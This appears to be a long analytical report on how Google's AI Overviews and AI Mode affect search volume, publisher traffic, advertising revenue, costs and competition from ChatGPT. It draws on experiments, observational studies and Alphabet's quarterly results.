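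More than 2 billion people were using AI Overviews by July 2025. That is weak evidence that people like the overviews, since Google shows them without being asked. AI Mode use is better evidence because people initially had to choose it. Himpfen, summarising Alphabet's results call for the third quarter of 2025, reports that AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users and that American queries had doubled during the quarter. By July 2026, Google reported more than 1 billion monthly users. The daily and monthly figures aren't comparable, and AI Mode's merger with AI Overviews will make future figures harder to interpret, because more people will reach AI Mode without looking for it.

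Google has also reported growth in total searches. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that queries reached a record high in the first quarter of 2026 (Peters, 2026). In October he said that queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years and credited the company's AI investments (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The growth included commercial queries, which matter most to advertisers. *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* (Southern, 2026) reported that revenue growth nevertheless slowed in the same quarter, partly because AI Mode brings in less advertising money.

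Pichai did not say how fast queries were growing, so his statement would be true whether growth had risen from 4% to 5% or from 10% to 20%. But it does rule out a general collapse in Google searches, which some people expected when chatbots became popular.

People also seem to be asking for different things. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, by Kanchwala, reports that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, and that one in five involves voice, images or documents. For example, someone can photograph a broken hinge and ask what the part is called, which is hard to do with keywords.

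### Better answers or more follow-up questions?

A rising number of queries could mean that the product is getting better or worse. Suppose someone used to plan a weekend in Lisbon with four short searches. With AI Mode, she might type one long question and be satisfied, so she would search less because the product had improved. Or she might ask three more questions, either because the answer gave her new ideas or because it was vague and she had to keep correcting it. If Google counts every follow-up, it would record four queries whichever the reason.

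The published figures don't distinguish between these cases. *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that Alphabet did not divide the growth between its search products or show whether AI answers were prompting extra follow-up searches. Repeat visits would be better evidence of satisfaction than a query count. Pichai said in April 2026 that people were "coming back to Search more", but he gave no figure.

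The length of AI Mode queries slightly supports Google's interpretation. If one long question replaces several short ones, the total number of queries should fall, so its growth suggests that people are asking additional questions. This is weak evidence, though, because a long first question can also lead to a long series of corrections.

Two economists ran an experiment in early 2026 that could help settle the matter. They gave some people AI answers and others none, then compared how much the two groups searched and how satisfied they were, although they were mainly interested in clicks.

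### An experiment on a thousand people's browsers

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a computer. Each participant installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of Google. A control group of 396 saw the ordinary page. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview before it became visible and moved the other results up. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

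The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to people in the group that couldn't see them. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search with and without an overview. "Website clicks" in the table excludes clicks on ads:

| | Overviews hidden | Ordinary Google | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website clicks per search, when Google produced an overview | 0.61 | 0.38 | – |
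| Share of those searches with no website click | 54% | 72% | – |
| Website clicks per search, all searches | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Share of all searches with no website click | 50% | 60% | 70% |

When an overview appeared, it reduced website clicks by 38% and made users 33% more likely to open none of the results (a zero-click search). The drop across all searches was smaller, about 19%, because Google produced overviews for only about 42% of queries. When Google did not produce one, the control group and the group without overviews clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. In Agarwal and Sen's June 2026 revision of the paper, the main estimates changed only slightly, from 38% and 33% to 39.8% and 34.5%.

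Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, and those lower down made no measurable difference. The effect was also larger among people who were comfortable with AI tools. They made about 0.28 more clicks per search when the overviews were hidden, compared with 0.15 more for everyone else, so websites may lose more visits as the public gets used to AI. The experiment found no change in ad clicks, but there were too few of them to detect a modest effect.

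In the survey at the end of the study, people with and without overviews gave Google almost identical scores for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, all around 4 out of 5. More than 95% of both groups had noticed no change or weren't sure. A feature that people don't miss is unlikely to be what keeps them loyal to Google. But the survey asked about search in general, and someone who saved ten seconds on a few dozen searches might not remember it two weeks later.

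Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their experiment does not rule out Google's claim that AI features lead people to search more. People without overviews made about 5 fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. Overviews could therefore have increased searching by a tenth or more without the experiment detecting it. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which is too short for people to form the habit of asking Google new kinds of questions.

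AI Mode scored much lower in the survey, at around 3 out of 5, and many people in that group dropped out or installed other software to avoid it. The people who stayed were probably those who disliked it least. But the extension forced AI Mode on the group for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website. People who choose AI Mode for a difficult question may well be happy with it. The results are therefore a warning against making AI Mode the only form of search, but not against offering it as an option.

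### What people do without an experiment

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, an observational study, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025, which included 68,879 distinct Google queries. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits.

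These figures can't show that the overviews caused the difference. Google shows overviews mainly for questions, and someone who asks how many feet are in a mile may not need a website whether or not an overview appears. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits, and the gap remained, but they couldn't adjust for how much the person wanted to know. They also collected the results pages in April, some weeks after the searches, so a page may not have contained an overview when the person saw it.

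The experiment suggests that this problem is limited. With overviews hidden, people averaged 0.61 website clicks on searches that would have triggered one and 0.66 on the rest, so the two kinds of search would have produced similar numbers of clicks without overviews. The experiment studied a different group of people a year later, but its results make it more plausible that overviews caused most of the difference in clicks that Pew found.

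### English Wikipedia against German and French

Another approach is to study a single large website before and after Google introduced AI Overviews. Wikipedia suits this because it publishes the number of visits each article gets from search engines and has versions of the same article in many languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and slightly more with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. American readers got AI Overviews in May 2024, while most German and French readers did not get them until 2025.

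Search traffic was falling in all three languages, so a before-and-after comparison of English articles alone would be misleading. Economists instead compare the English decline with the decline in another language, a method called difference-in-differences. In the German comparison, the average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before the launch and 3,559 afterwards, or 84.3% as many. The average for the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 89.2% as many. English traffic was therefore about 5.5% lower than if it had followed the German trend (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). The French comparison gives 4.8%.

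Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. An earlier version of their paper put the decline at about 15%. Others, including Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, have cited that figure, but the October 2026 revision replaced it with smaller estimates.

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the entire loss, even a 5% overall decline means their search visits fell by roughly 13%. That is closer to the 19% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The study's weakness is that anything else that affected English readers more than German and French ones after May 2024 would produce the same result. One obvious possibility is faster American adoption of ChatGPT. English and French traffic also differed somewhat before the launch, though in the opposite direction to the later decline.

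### Publishers' complaints and Google's reply

Publishers argue that AI Overviews use their work to answer readers' questions, so they lose the visits that used to fund it. DMG Media, the owner of MailOnline, reported that clicks fell by nearly 90% for certain searches, according to Search Engine Journal. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. A survey of premium publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next found a much smaller typical loss, with Google referrals down by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025.

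It is hard to know how much of publishers' traffic losses Google's AI caused. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, and the company cut 21% of its staff. But that period began two years before Google made AI Overviews standard for American users. Changes to Google's ranking, competition from social media and some readers' move to chatbots could all have contributed. Publishers with the worst losses are also the most likely to make news, so the reported cases may overstate the typical loss.

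Google replies that AI answers make searching easier, so people search more and find websites they would otherwise have missed. It said in July 2026 that its AI features were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". AI Overviews already had 2 billion users a year earlier. Across that many people, 2 billion clicks a week would be one each, and 9 billion would be 4.5 each. Neither figure would measure how many websites those people would have visited without AI, which is what the publishers are complaining about.

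Google and the publishers could both be right, because total clicks equal the number of searches multiplied by clicks per search. If clicks per search fall by 19%, as they did in the experiment, searches must rise by about 23% to keep total clicks to websites the same, assuming the extra searches lead to websites as often as existing ones do. Google has never published the growth rate needed to check whether searches have risen that much.

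Google has also argued that the remaining clicks are more valuable, because people who still click after reading an overview are more interested in what they find. Agarwal and Sen tested this too, and found that people who had seen overviews stayed on the websites no longer than people who had not, and were no less likely to leave quickly. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks, so being cited in one does little to make up for lost visits.

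The harm varies by site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments and more active commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit seldom appeared near the top of ordinary results, so it had fewer clicks to lose. It also had more attention to gain, because it is one of the sources that the overviews cite most often.

### When the sources lose their readers

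Google's AI answers depend on pages that other people pay to produce. Websites let Google copy and index their pages in return for visitors, and AI answers reduce the number of visitors Google sends. At least half of the pages cited in the overviews collected by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery carried display advertising, so their owners lose money when fewer readers visit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a site funded by advertising would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month if it lost as many visits as Wikipedia did. Wikipedia sells no ads, but its volunteers may write less if fewer people read their work.

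If enough publishers cut staff or close, Gemini will have fewer good pages to work from, and Google's answers will get worse. Nobody has yet measured such a decline. It would probably be slow and uneven, since many pages, such as those published by shops, governments and hobbyists, don't depend on advertising revenue. Original reporting, product testing and detailed travel advice look more vulnerable because they are expensive to produce and easy to summarise.

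Individual publishers can do little about the clicks they lose to AI Overviews. Britain's competition regulator has proposed letting them keep their pages out of AI Overviews without leaving Search. But if one newspaper withdraws, Gemini can usually write a similar answer from competing publishers' pages. The overview still appears above the newspaper's link and draws clicks away from it, but no longer cites the newspaper. Publishers would have more bargaining power if they withdrew together, but each would then be tempted to return and become one of the few sources cited.

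In Teece's terms, the open web is a complementary asset that Google needs but doesn't own. Rival AI search products need it too, so a decline in the web would not necessarily help them overtake Google. It would make search less useful in general, and Google might have to pay for material it has long used for free. Google already has a data-sharing agreement with Reddit, but Agarwal and Sen describe Reddit as hesitant to renew such deals. They expect large publishers to negotiate payments more easily than small ones, so licensing could keep the big news sites in business while the specialist sites that answer unusual questions disappear.

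## What AI search does to Google's advertising revenue and costs

AI answers that take visits from publishers cost Google money only if they also reduce clicks on ads or the price of those clicks. Search revenue growth accelerated until early 2026, which suggested that neither was happening. Growth then slowed sharply in the third quarter, and Google named AI Mode as one of the reasons.

### Five quarters of search revenue

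Google Search & other revenue grew 15% year on year according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and 19% according to its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Two quarters later, growth was 12%, as Xinhua reported from Alphabet's results. Alphabet reports in dollars but sells ads in many currencies, so a weaker dollar makes its growth look faster. The last column shows how many percentage points this added to Alphabet's total revenue growth.

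| Quarter | Google Search & other | Growth on a year earlier | Currency effect, all of Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% | +1 point |
| Q4 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% | +1 point |
| Q1 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% | +3 points |
| Q2 2026 | $63.27 billion | 17% | +1 point |
| Q3 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% | Negative |

Subtracting the company-wide currency effect from Search growth leaves about 14% for the first quarter in the table and 16% for each of the next three. The adjustment is rough because the share of revenue earned abroad may differ between Search and the rest of Alphabet. But it suggests that exchange rates explain most of the early 2026 peak and not most of the later drop. Alphabet had forecast that exchange rates would slightly reduce growth in the third quarter of 2026. If they took one point off, the underlying rate was about 13%, still three points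 lower than in the previous quarter.

Search revenue also barely changed between the second and third quarters of 2026, whereas it rose by more than 4% between the same quarters of 2025. The football World Cup may have raised second-quarter revenue a little, since PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, reported that Search use hit a record during the tournament. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had warned in July that comparisons would get harder because Search growth had begun to accelerate a year earlier. Analysts knew about both factors but still expected about $1.5 billion more revenue than Google reported.

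### Fewer extra clicks

Alphabet's quarterly regulatory filing splits the growth into changes in clicks and prices. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose by 8% and the average price per click by 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together these give growth of 12.3% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123), matching the reported figure. Like the revenue figure, both measures include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, but not ads on other companies' websites.

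Over the first nine months of 2026, paid clicks rose by 11% and the price per click by 4%. Clicks must therefore have grown by roughly 12% or 13% in the first half before slowing to 8% in the third quarter, while price growth hardly changed. A stronger dollar reduces the dollar price of a click in Berlin, but the click still counts as one. Exchange rates may have hidden a faster rise in prices, but they can't explain why clicks grew more slowly.

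A shortage of searches cannot explain the slower growth in paid clicks either, because Google said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. If query growth sped up while click growth fell by about four points, growth in paid clicks per query must have fallen by at least four points, whatever the unpublished query figures are. For example, if queries grew by 10% in the first half and 12% in the third quarter, paid clicks per query would have gone from rising by about 2% to falling by nearly 4%.

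This is some of the best evidence so far for the commoditisation argument in Google's case, but it covers only one quarter, and changes in Maps or Google Play ads could also have affected the click figures.

### What an AI Mode query earns

In October 2026, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave analysts two reasons for the slowdown. One was exchange rates, which he expected to hurt again the following quarter. The other, according to Zhao's *谷歌的“大麻烦”* ("Google's 'big trouble'"), was that AI Mode queries were growing strongly and earned less than other searches. Schindler did not say how much less.

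A year earlier, Schindler had told analysts that AI Overviews made money at "approximately the same rate" even with the ads Google was already showing around them. The two statements are compatible because they describe different products. An AI Overview sits on an ordinary results page, with room for ads above and below it. This fits Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which hiding the overviews made no detectable difference to ad clicks. AI Mode has no ordinary results page, so Google needed new kinds of ads for it.

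Google was slow to put ads in AI Mode. It was still testing them in October 2025, and in February 2026 Alphabet described its efforts as the early stages of an experiment. By July it had added several formats. Direct Offers shows a retailer's discount to someone who seems ready to buy, and Highlighted Answers puts labelled sponsored links inside a list that Gemini has written. Some of the gap in earnings may therefore reflect how few ads AI Mode has carried.

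Revenue per query also depends on what people ask. An analyst on the October 2025 call said that about 20% of Google searches have historically been commercial. If people mainly use AI Mode for homework and medical questions, it would earn little per query even with as many ads as the ordinary results page. Follow-up questions would also lower the average. Someone who asks four questions before clicking on a hotel ad may produce the same total revenue as someone who clicks after one search, but a quarter as much per query.

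Queries that earn little or nothing don't reduce Google's revenue if they are additional to the searches people would have made anyway. But Schindler described AI Mode as slowing revenue growth, which makes sense only if some AI Mode queries replaced ordinary searches that would have earned more. Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, raised a similar concern, asking whether AI was affecting more of the searches that make money.

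Sundar Pichai compared the shift to AI search with the shift to mobile phones more than a decade ago, when Google focused on the user's experience and revenue followed. The comparison is reasonable, since Google's advertising business grew enormously on phones. But a phone search still produced a ranked list in which an ad could sit above the first result. An ad in a conversation has to compete with an answer that may already have recommended a product, and users may trust the answer less if they suspect someone paid for it.

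### How much query growth is enough?

Google can earn less per query and still increase its total revenue if people search more. How much search volume must grow depends on how many queries move to AI search and how much Google earns from each one there.

Suppose an ordinary query earns r on average, and a share s of all queries moves to a format that earns only a fraction a of that. The remaining queries earn r as before, so average revenue per query becomes:

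r × (1 − s) + r × a × s = r × (1 − s(1 − a))

If the total number of queries grows by g, revenue stays level when:

(1 + g)(1 − s(1 − a)) = 1

With a fifth of queries in AI Mode (s = 0.2) and each earning half as much as before (a = 0.5), the average falls by 10%. Queries then have to grow by 11%, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11. If AI Mode's share is two-fifths, the average falls by 20% and the necessary growth is 25%. These inputs are purely illustrative, since Google publishes neither s nor a. The table gives the necessary growth for a wider range:

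| Share of queries in AI Mode | Each earns 80% as much | Each earns 50% as much | Each earns 20% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| 40% | 9% | 25% | 47% |
| 60% | 14% | 43% | 92% |

The necessary growth rises faster than AI Mode's share, so a format that does little damage at a small share could do a lot once it becomes the normal way to search. Better ads help most when the share is high. At a 60% share, raising AI Mode's earnings from half to four-fifths of an ordinary query's would reduce the necessary growth from 43% to 14%.

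The condition also shows why additional queries do not reduce revenue. If 100 ordinary searches continue and people add 25 in AI Mode, AI Mode has a 20% share and total queries grow by 25%. That is more than the 11% needed, and revenue rises by 12.5%.

All these figures compare Google before and after the whole shift, which might take several years. The effect on growth in any one year depends on how much AI Mode's share of queries changes that year. If each AI Mode query earns half as much and the share rises from 20% to 30%, average revenue per query falls by a further 5.6%. If the share then stays at 30%, AI Mode no longer slows growth, but Google still earns less per query than it used to.

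Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, considers all but one of the reasons Google gives for the slowdown temporary. Currency effects and difficult year-on-year comparisons usually fade within about a year. The effect of AI Mode could last much longer, because its share probably has a long way to rise.

Google partly controls that share because it decides how prominently to offer AI Mode. By early 2026, it had made it seamless to move from an AI Overview into an AI Mode conversation. A company concerned only with next year's revenue would have made the move harder, so Google's choice suggests that it worries more about losing users to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

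### Gemini inside the ad system

Google also uses Gemini to choose and write ads, including those on ordinary results pages. This could raise revenue per query across Search and make up for some of what AI Mode loses.

Advertisers have traditionally told Google which keywords should trigger their ads. A coat shop might choose "wool coat" and "winter jacket". Someone who types "what should I wear to an outdoor wedding in February" uses none of those words, so the shop may never enter the auction. Gemini can match this query to the shop's ad by inferring that a warm, smart coat would suit the occasion. It also helps Google judge each ad's relevance, which affects its ranking, and understand queries in languages other than English. Google's automated bidding uses Gemini to adjust an advertiser's bid to what the searcher seems to want.

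Advertisers buy this mainly through AI Max. When an advertiser turns it on, Google can match its ads to queries beyond its chosen keywords and rewrite their text to suit the search. In the last quarter of 2025, advertisers used Gemini to create nearly 70 million pieces of ad material through AI Max and Performance Max, a related product that automates whole campaigns. By April 2026, the two products accounted for more than 30% of Google customers' spending on Search. Half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max by July.

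Google reports that advertisers using these products get an average of 15% more conversions (sales, sign-ups or other results they want), or 15% more value from them, for a similar return on each dollar spent. It also reports that one advertiser, the online marketplace Etsy, gained 10% in search volume, and that 15% of those queries were new to its business.

In independent tests published in November 2025, AI Max had a higher cost per conversion than traditional keyword matching within the same campaigns, according to PPC Land. This result and the 15% figure could both be correct, since AI Max may find extra customers who cost more to reach, giving an advertiser more sales at a higher average cost. But Google measured the 15% itself, and the advertisers in its examples are presumably among those that did best.

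Adoption of AI Max doesn't settle the question either. Google scheduled an older automated format, Dynamic Search Ads, to retire in September 2026 and automatically moved advertisers using it to AI Max, so later adoption figures will include advertisers that never chose AI Max.

Google can gain from AI Max even where advertisers don't, because adding an advertiser to an auction can raise the price of a click. In the earlier example, the winner paid $5.01 a click to beat an Ad Rank of 50. If AI Max enters a third advertiser with a rank of 70, the winner pays $7.01 for the same click. Google gains more from searches that previously had no ads, and it says AI Max has opened up billions of these. The gains will last only if the additional clicks produce sales, since advertisers can lower their bids or turn the feature off.

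Search revenue growth of 17% to 19% between late 2025 and mid-2026 is consistent with Google's claim that Gemini has made its ads more effective. This growth is the strongest financial evidence for the reinforcement argument, because a rival with an equally good model would still lack Google's advertisers. However, Google has not published a comparison of Search revenue with and without Gemini, and exchange rates were also favourable during this period.

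### The cost of an answer

An ordinary results page is cheap to produce because Google does most of the work in advance, when it indexes the web. An AI answer takes much more computing when the user searches. Google has never said what an AI answer costs, but in April 2026 Pichai said that the cost of core AI responses in Search had fallen by more than 30% since Google upgraded AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3.

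A lower cost per answer may not reduce Google's total spending on answers, because use of AI Mode has been growing quickly. If each answer costs 30% less, a 43% increase in the number of answers brings the total back to where it was (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

Google needs more additional queries to break even once costs are included. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary search earns 2 cents and costs 0.2 cents to answer, while an AI Mode query earns 1 cent and costs 0.4 cents. If a fifth of queries used AI Mode, Google would need 11% more queries to keep revenue level and 15% more to keep profit level. Cutting the cost of AI answers by 30% would lower the second figure only to 14%, and even if AI answers cost nothing, it would still be nearly 10%. In this example, AI Mode's lower revenue per query reduces profit more than its higher computing costs do, so better ads would help Google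 more than cheaper chips.

Google's accounts don't show AI answers reducing its profits. Google Services, the division that contains Search, YouTube and consumer subscriptions, had an operating margin of 42.5% in the third quarter of 2025, excluding a $3.5 billion European fine. The margin was 45.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and 41.8% in the second. Profits from YouTube or subscriptions could be offsetting a decline in Search, and the division's results exclude most of the cost of shared Gemini research. Still, a severe rise in the cost of running searches would probably have shown up in the margin by now.

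Google's traffic acquisition costs, which include payments for access to searchers, rose by 10% in the second quarter of 2026, while its advertising revenue rose by 14%. This part of what Google spends to defend Search therefore fell as a share of advertising revenue.

### Capital spending and the cloud business

Alphabet's spending on computing equipment looks much more alarming. Free cash flow, the cash a company generates from its operations minus its capital spending, fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion in a year:

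| Quarter | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Alphabet's operating profit nevertheless rose by 30% in the third quarter of 2026. That profit reflects only part of what Alphabet is spending on AI, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it will be in use. Each year's share is called depreciation. If Alphabet buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it pays the $6 billion at once, but annual profit falls by only $1 billion. Depreciation was $21.1 billion in 2025, 38% more than in 2024, and the purchases of 2026 will keep raising it for years.

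Only part of this spending goes to defending Search. Alphabet told investors in February that the money would pay for developing frontier models, improving its consumer products and advertising, and meeting demand from customers of Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI models to other companies. Alphabet does not publish how the money is divided, but Google Cloud's growth suggests that it receives a large share. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Google Cloud provided about 60% of the increase in Alphabet's revenue over that year, and Search about 27%.

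Much of the demand is already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had a backlog of $567.7 billion, which is money customers have agreed to pay for future services. A year earlier, the backlog for Google Cloud alone was $155 billion, and Ashkenazi was already telling analysts that customers wanted more computing than Google could supply. Some of those customers compete with Gemini, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which planned in 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips.

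Alphabet can profit from generative AI even if people search less, because it rents computing equipment to companies whose products may draw users away from Google. This income makes the company more durable, but it doesn't strengthen Search.

The cloud business also exposes Search's profits to a new risk. According to Rijo, Alphabet sold $49.6 billion of new shares in June 2026 to help pay for AI infrastructure, and by the end of September it had promised its suppliers $924.4 billion. Those commitments equal almost four years of Search revenue at the current rate. If cloud customers cut their plans or couldn't pay, Alphabet would still owe much of the money, and most of the cash would have to come from advertising.

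## ChatGPT as a rival to Google Search

Advertising can cover Alphabet's commitments only if people keep using Google for the searches that advertisers pay for. ChatGPT is the most popular alternative, with more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). But someone can use ChatGPT to write cover letters and still search Google as often as before, so user numbers alone don't show that Google is losing searches. Researchers need to track the same people's use of both services. Three teams have done this with data from Comscore, which records the web browsing of a large panel of American households.

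### Searches before and after taking up ChatGPT

*Answering Without Referring* (Shi, Zhu and Gu, 2026) uses the most recent of these data, which cover desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. During this period OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search, which lets the chatbot look up web pages before it answers. OpenAI released it to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to free users with an account on 16 December, and to people without an account on 5 February 2025.

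Shi and colleagues limited their analysis of search to 45,386 households that opened at least four web pages every month. This kept households that had stopped using their computers from being mistaken for ones that had stopped using Google. They counted each results page on Google, Bing or Yahoo as one conventional search.

They dated a household's adoption of ChatGPT to the first of at least three consecutive weeks of use. As in the Wikipedia study, they used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in weekly searches at 1,008 such households with the change over the same weeks at households that adopted later.

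The 1,008 households averaged 35.3 searches a week before adoption. Relative to the later adopters, they then searched more before they searched less:

| Weeks since adoption | Change in weekly searches | Share of the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +8.8 | +25% |
| 4 to 19 | −5.7 | −16% |
| 20 to 30 | −13.8 | −39% |

The 39% fall comes mainly from households that adopted ChatGPT before February, because the data stop in July. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 13% to about 65%.

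If ChatGPT Search makes the chatbot a better substitute for Google, people who started using ChatGPT once everyone had access to the search feature should have cut back on Google sooner than earlier adopters. Consistent with this, the 642 households that started on or after 5 February made about 15 fewer searches a week than expected between 4 and 19 weeks after adoption, while the 366 that started earlier had barely changed. But only 54 of the later households could be followed as far as week 19. When the later group was limited to those 54 for the whole period, the gap between the groups over the first 20 weeks fell from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. A statistical test also suggested that the two groups' searches were following different trends before either started using ChatGPT.

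The bigger problem is that households chose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who loses her job may ask ChatGPT for help with applications and search Google for vacancies in the same week. Once she finds work, she needs both less, so her searches would rise and then fall even if ChatGPT had replaced none of them. Self-selection could also hide a loss to Google. If a new project doubles a person's questions and she takes half of them to ChatGPT, her searches stay level. Shi and colleagues therefore don't claim that adopting ChatGPT caused the fall.

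### When ChatGPT Search opened to everyone

The February launch avoids part of this problem because OpenAI chose the date. Shi and colleagues identified 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account, and so gained web search on 5 February without choosing to. They compared these households with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT, over the 18 weeks before the launch and the 25 weeks after.

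ChatGPT use rose, but the average effect on conventional searches was zero, give or take about 3.7 a week. Households that had made no more than 18.5 searches a week before February cut back by 3.7 a week, or about 36%. For households that had searched more, the estimate was a rise of 2.9 a week, too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

This may be because the two groups use search for different things. Light searchers' queries led more often to online tools, such as Microsoft's Math Solver, and less often to social media. ChatGPT can solve an equation itself, but someone who wants a particular YouTube video still has to go to YouTube. A drop among light searchers also hurts Google less, since they account for few of its queries.

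The 36% figure calls for caution. Shi and colleagues chose the cutoff for dividing households after trying others, and a different statistical method reduced the fall to 2.8 searches a week. Light searchers also made about 33 fewer searches every nine weeks, while their recorded use of ChatGPT rose by only about one session, which can hardly replace that many searches. Comscore's data capture very few conversations by people without accounts, so the true increase in ChatGPT use was probably larger, but nobody knows by how much.

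The estimate also depends on the comparison group. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Shi and colleagues combined all three launch dates, compared ChatGPT users with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude, and found that wider access cut searches by 9.4%. Gemini users are arguably a fairer comparison because they had also tried a chatbot. However, some of them may have been replacing Google searches with Gemini, and comparing the two groups misses any decline they share.

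The 39% fall after adoption and the absence of an overall effect in February can both be right, because the first figure is for people who began using ChatGPT regularly, while the second is for existing users who gained one extra feature. Many of these existing users had used ChatGPT too casually to open an account. Some may have moved their easiest questions to it long before February.

Neither comparison includes phones, so a household that appears to search less may have moved from Google on its computer to Google on its phone. Leaving out phones can also make ChatGPT's effect look too small. Someone who has used the ChatGPT phone app for a year still counts as a future user until she opens ChatGPT on her computer, so the comparison group may include people who have already cut back on searching.

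### Why two earlier studies disagree

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three-week definition of adoption to Comscore data from 2022 and 2023. The 2,041 households in the study had adopted ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard (now Gemini). Their searches hardly changed for about five months, then fell to more than 20% below their earlier level. Most chatbots at that time could not search the web, so a larger fall in Shi and colleagues' later data would not be surprising.

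Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *Beyond Search*, that chatbots can complement search. They followed 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. These people's searches jumped when they started and then gradually declined, and they searched more in the weeks when they used chatbots more. In separate 2025 data on 308 Chrome users, those who used chatbots did so in only about 8% of their browsing sessions, usually alongside a search engine.

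The three studies disagree less than they seem to. Gholami and colleagues stopped 12 weeks after adoption, and their estimates become very uncertain from week 8, whereas the decline in searches that Padilla and colleagues found begins at about week 20. The first four weeks of Shi and colleagues' data, taken alone, would also suggest that ChatGPT makes people search more. People search more in weeks when they use chatbots heavily, but this may just be because they are busy, since a student with an essay due will use both. On balance, the three studies suggest that ChatGPT replaces some searches but that the effect takes months to appear, although all three have to account for people choosing when to start using it.

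Gholami and colleagues also found that when people switched between a search engine and a chatbot and did not switch back, 60% of the moves were from search to the chatbot. This should worry Google more than the study's main result does. If people routinely start with search and finish with a chatbot, some of them will probably start skipping the search.

### Fewer searches per person, more in total

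Google's queries can grow at their fastest rate in five years even if ChatGPT users search less. The studies compare how much these users search with how much they would have searched without ChatGPT, and other people may search more.

The percentage drop in total searches equals the share that regular ChatGPT users would otherwise have made, multiplied by the fraction by which they cut back. About 3% of the households in Shi and colleagues' panel began using ChatGPT regularly during the study. If they would otherwise have made 3% of all searches and cut back by 39%, the total would fall by only 1.2%, which is easy to miss in a growing business.

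ChatGPT has become far more popular since then. If its regular users would otherwise have made a third of all Google searches, the same 39% cut in their searches would lower the total by 13%. Underlying demand would then have to grow by 21% for total searches to rise by 5%, though this growth could be spread over several years because people take up ChatGPT gradually. Google's continued growth therefore suggests that the cut is smaller on phones and outside the United States, or that something else has greatly increased searching. Google's own AI features are an obvious candidate, particularly if follow-up questions count as queries.

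### A fifth of Google's volume

In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's search-like queries were about a fifth of Google's. He also said ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months, bringing the total to 1.2 billion (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*).

Fry counts a search each time ChatGPT goes to the web to answer a question. The count excludes tasks such as defining a term or giving simple instructions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026) ("OpenAI says ChatGPT's search queries have reached 20% of Google's"), which drew on The Verge's coverage. Fry gave no source for Google's volume.

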